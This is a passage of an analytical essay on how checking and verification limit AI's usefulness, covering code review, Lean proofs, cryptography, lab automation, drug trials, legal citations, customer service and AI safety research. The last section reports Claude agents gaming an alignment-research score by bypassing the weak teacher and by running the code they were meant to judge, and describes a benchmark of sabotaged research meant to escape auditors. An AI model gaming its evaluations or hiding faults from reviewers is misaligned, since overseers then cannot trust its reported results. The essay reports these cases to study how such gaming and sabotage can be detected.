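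Quality assurance, compliance and design review, all on O'Reilly's list, are also kinds of checking, and AI that speeds up coding gives each of them more work. Product decisions are different, because someone has to decide what the company wants before anyone can check whether it got it. Liang's novelty bottleneck is about this kind of work, and faster review wouldn't remove it.

Making code easier to produce has also mixed the two together. Gill says product managers used to decide which ideas deserved engineers' time, because that time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into a pull request, so the reviewer is often the first person to ask whether the company needs the feature. Murphy-Hill similarly found that reviewers' work is shifting towards design and intent. Some of the extra review time in Chen and Stratton's data may therefore go to decisions that companies used to make before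 anyone wrote code. A company could save that time by deciding earlier what it wants, without weakening its checks.

The explanation that review works as a safeguard has the best evidence of these, but that evidence depends heavily on the bug reports. Much more code went in, the number of reported bugs per developer didn't clearly change, and reviewers sent more of the code back. We would expect this if reviewers were catching the additional mistakes, but also if some of those mistakes hadn't been found yet, or if customers ran into them and nobody filed a report.

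A count of bug reports also gives a misspelled button the same weight as a day-long outage. Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton have no data on outages or other incidents. In one of their 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-written code had caused outages and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Firms that pay for Jellyfish may also be more disciplined than most. Demirer and colleagues can't supply the missing evidence, because they infer quality only from ratings and downloads.

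The missing data matter because managers now have a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff points out that approval times fall when a company improves its tests and makes changes smaller, but they also fall when reviewers stop reading. The two causes look the same on a dashboard until something breaks. To tell them apart, a company has to count the faults that reach customers, and only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations do.

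## Where checking slows other fields

Software teams can at least run their tests before anyone reads the code. Other fields also have quick checks, but these often settle a narrower question than the one people care about. The times in this table are rough:

| Field | Quick check | Slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program goes through the proof (minutes to days) | Experts confirm that it proves the intended theorem and work out why it is true (days to years) |
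| Laboratory science | An instrument identifies the product (hours) | Other researchers re-examine or repeat the work (months to years) |
| Medicine | Lab tests and small safety trials (months) | Larger trials show whether the drug works (years) |
| Law | Someone looks up a cited case (minutes) | A court rules on the argument (months to years) |
| Customer service | A program compares the database with the policy (seconds) | The customer complains or leaves (days to months) |
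| AI safety research | A benchmark produces a score (hours) | Developers learn whether the method works on models in use (unknown) |

If the verifiability claim is right, AI should have got furthest where the quick check covers most of what people want.

### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. People can build on mathlib, Lean's shared library, which already contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

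Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. So mathematics became much easier to verify partly because AI learned to write formal proofs.

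A checker that never passes a wrong proof is especially valuable when most attempts fail. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%). If the model had written up a proof for all 4,000 and human referees had passed one wrong proof in ten, they would have accepted about 377 wrong proofs along with the 234 right ones.

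Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and none had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because about 45% of the papers had some Lean code, so three errors scattered at random would all have fallen in papers without any about one time in six.

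Even so, mathematics is the clearest success for the verifiability claim. In July 2025, Wei forecast that AI would solve problems with objective, quickly checked answers within a few years, and AI solved some of the most famous ones within 17 months. Labs had another reason to work on them, because solving a famous problem attracts press coverage.

### Does the theorem say what people meant?

A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and verified software has the same problem with its specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

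That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake is dangerous when it leaves a true theorem that is easier to prove than the intended one. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

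The invariant subspace problem shows how much one term can matter. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. In December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude settled the question by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Mathematicians had found operators like this in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the Lean statement had said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", Lean would have accepted a proof of a result that was nearly 40 years old.

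*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expands every definition in the statement and confirms that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. GCY also reran the proof in three separate checkers. The audit notes that two preprints from 2023 claim to prove the opposite, so both must be wrong unless Lean or mathlib has an error. In three years, human readers hadn't determined whether either preprint's proof was correct.

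Checking the statement takes little work when mathlib already has the right definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can also take a lot. To confirm one AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. One draft uses over 10,000 lines beyond mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry.

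Physics adds the difficulty of deciding which definitions are right. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts spent much of the next month comparing the definitions with standard ones. Their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that OpenAI's formal test was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers don't test.

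Lean can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with code that tries to mislead its user, and recommends extra checking tools for both. This caution is reasonable, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-fixed bug that made Lean appear to accept an absurd proof. Running several independent checkers makes such a bug much less likely to decide the result.

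### Solving a problem without understanding it

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote it with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), every checker run on the proof has accepted it, but nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that "nobody" understands the proof, yet he trusts it more than any other.

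Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A person who proved a theorem had to understand the proof, but a lab can now use AI to get a proof without understanding it.

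The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, takes a similar view. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement historic but expects an "arduous" journey to the human understanding that it requires. It says its prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

Some proofs take far longer to understand than others. The invariant subspace paper is five pages, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a readable explanation of the construction. For the Riemann hypothesis, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline, but working through the full argument could take years. Formalising a proof that people already understand may add very little. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did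 it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version.

People who want to understand a result usually read the written proof, and Lean may not have checked that version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's written proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force doesn't correspond to its Lean proof. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but the written proof could still contain a mistake.

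Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the earlier result about programs that halt, this result concerns arbitrary texts. In practice, an author can clarify an ambiguous sentence when asked, but that becomes harder when AI translates millions of lines at a time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a poorly done mass formalisation would probably cause lasting damage.

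The Fields medallists' objection fits the verifiability claim well, since no program can score whether a mathematician has understood something, and understanding is the part that lags. But the objection limits what "AI can do mathematics" means. A company that needs the theorem to be true can use the Riemann proof today, before students are able to learn from it.

### When a correct theorem needs a panel

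On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which designers hope will withstand attacks by quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems. The others support the security of some lattice systems.

The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than it would under an exponential attack. Whether anyone's data is at risk also depends on the constants. Suppose a quasi-polynomial attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(c(log₂ n)²) steps. At n = 1,024, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps if c is 1, which is less than the 2¹²⁸ that designers often aim for. If c is 3, it is 2³⁰⁰, which is far too many to run. Someone also has to work out whether real systems use the structure that the attack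 exploits, and how large a quantum computer the attack needs.

A panel of cryptographers did this work in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. They expect the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On December 3 the US standards agency said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

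An earlier case needed the same kind of judgement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found in July that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme, but affected no production systems. A proof checker can't measure how much a weakness matters in practice, which depends both on how serious it is and on whether banks or others rely on the scheme.

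The verifiability claim correctly predicted that AI would find such results, but it gives little guidance on what organisations should do with them. The experts judged quickly in this case because the question was urgent and they had only four papers to assess. If a model produced 700 results, as OpenAI's did in mathematics, the panel would become the bottleneck.

### Laboratories and clinical trials

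Laboratory instruments can check an AI's work automatically, but the software that interprets their readings can be wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Software identified each product from the pattern of X-rays it scattered.

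Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the 41 compounds the laboratory's software had accepted as new was actually new. Many were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software assumed. The robots had done much of the physical work properly, but specialists had to go through the patterns themselves to check whether the products were new.

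In medicine, even a perfect check takes time. A drug that is supposed to slow a disease over a year needs at least a year of testing, however quickly AI designed it. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted how such drugs had done so far:

| Stage | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dosage in a small group | 21 of 24 |
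| Phase II | Whether the drug seems to work in patients | 4 of 10 |

The first result is well above the industry's usual rate, and the second is close to it. This fits the verifiability claim, because laboratory tests give quick feedback on whether a molecule is likely to be toxic or reach the bloodstream, but not on whether it will cure patients. The evidence is thin, though. With only ten drugs, the true phase II success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Companies also choose which drugs to take into trials, so the figures depend on their judgement as well as on the AI.

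### Invented citations in court

Almost anyone can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, and a lawyer can do it in a minute or two. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing cases that AI made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions dealing with such material had passed 1,000 entries by spring 2026.

The number isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI for their filings without trouble, and it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. But in every entry, a quick check was available and nobody did it in time. Like firms that skip checks because others bear the loss, people who file unchecked briefs save time, while opposing lawyers and judges spend theirs finding the errors. Fines shift some of that burden back to the filers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of this kind, a New York judge fined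 two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023.

Looking up a case also doesn't show whether it supports the argument. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that search real legal databases. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and newer ones may be much better, but checking for this kind of mistake is still slow because someone has to read the case.

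In law, the verifiability claim predicts technology well but behaviour badly. Developers can easily have a program reject citations that aren't in a database. Judging a brief's reasoning is more like judging the report on Brazil, since the ruling may come years later and may depend on other things.

### Customer service

A program can check whether an agent changed a booking correctly, as τ-bench does. Checking whether the agent helped the customer is harder, because a customer who gives up looks the same in the company's records as one whose problem is solved, unless they complain or someone asks them.

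The best-known measurement comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the worker decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Because a person read every suggestion, the study is evidence for AI with a built-in human check and doesn't show how well agents would answer customers alone.

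Some companies removed that check early. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. That figure was quick to measure and looked excellent. But in 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on costs had lowered quality. The company began hiring people for customer service again, though it kept the AI for much of the routine work.

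Customer service went to AI earlier than one would expect from the verifiability claim, and the delegation rule probably explains why. Suppose a chat costs $6 with a person and $0.50 with an AI, the AI fails one customer in five, and each failure costs $10. Without any check, the AI costs an average of $2.50 per chat, including failures, which is less than half the cost of a person. If each failure cost $30, the average would be $6.50, and the company should go back to people. Companies can therefore automate work that is hard to check if mistakes are cheap enough, but they can easily underestimate the cost of customers who leave without complaining.

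### How companies limit the agents they use

Most companies that use agents seem to deal with unreliability by keeping tasks short and people involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had agents serving real users. They found that 68% of production agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% of teams depend mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge.

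By the compounding rule, an agent with two nines (99%) of reliability per step can take about ten steps before its chance of making no mistake falls below 90%. The survey predates the coding agents that Karpathy said "basically work", so the limit has probably risen since, at least for software.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some evidence of this. In the company's coding tool, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, though most stretches were far shorter. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something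 looked wrong.

Software made up nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's public interface, which fits the verifiability claim, although programmers also tend to adopt new tools early. Across all kinds of work, about 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, so they are estimates. If they are roughly right, companies mostly use agents where someone can still undo a mistake, and the data can't show how well agents would perform with less supervision.

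### AI safety research

Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to build a detector for models that lie, and the detector finds no lies in a model. The model may be honest, or the detector may not work, and the result would look the same either way. The researcher can test the detector on a model trained to lie, but it might still miss a model that learned to lie in some other way.

Safety research is easier to automate when researchers can turn a safety question into a score. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, did this for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods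 and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97.

The agents' best method was much less successful outside the original test. On new tasks, it scored 0.94 in maths but 0.47 in coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it with a larger model in the company's own training system. Some agents had also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose that, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. People caught these tricks because they knew what the experiment was supposed to show.

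The verifiability claim predicted the high score well. But only a small part of safety research has a score like this, and even here the more important result came from the slower check of using the method on a model that people rely on.

*ASMR-Bench* (2026) measures how well auditors detect deliberately hidden faults. It changes details in the code of nine machine-learning research projects, such as the training data or how the program calculates results. The method still matches the description in each project's paper, but the experiment leads to a different conclusion. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair fixed the fault in 42% of cases. People working with AI help also struggled.

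These faults were harder to find than most honest mistakes, because people had designed them to escape notice. The auditors found faults planted by AI models more easily, though a model as capable as the one that planted them still missed some. Newer models may be better at both finding and hiding faults.

A lab could use the same approach to check its own reviewers. If it plants 50 faults in its agents' research and the reviewers find 45, it can estimate their false acceptance rate at about 10%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. If everyone at the lab shares a mistaken idea of what a safe model looks like, nobody will plant that mistake, and the reviewers will always miss it.
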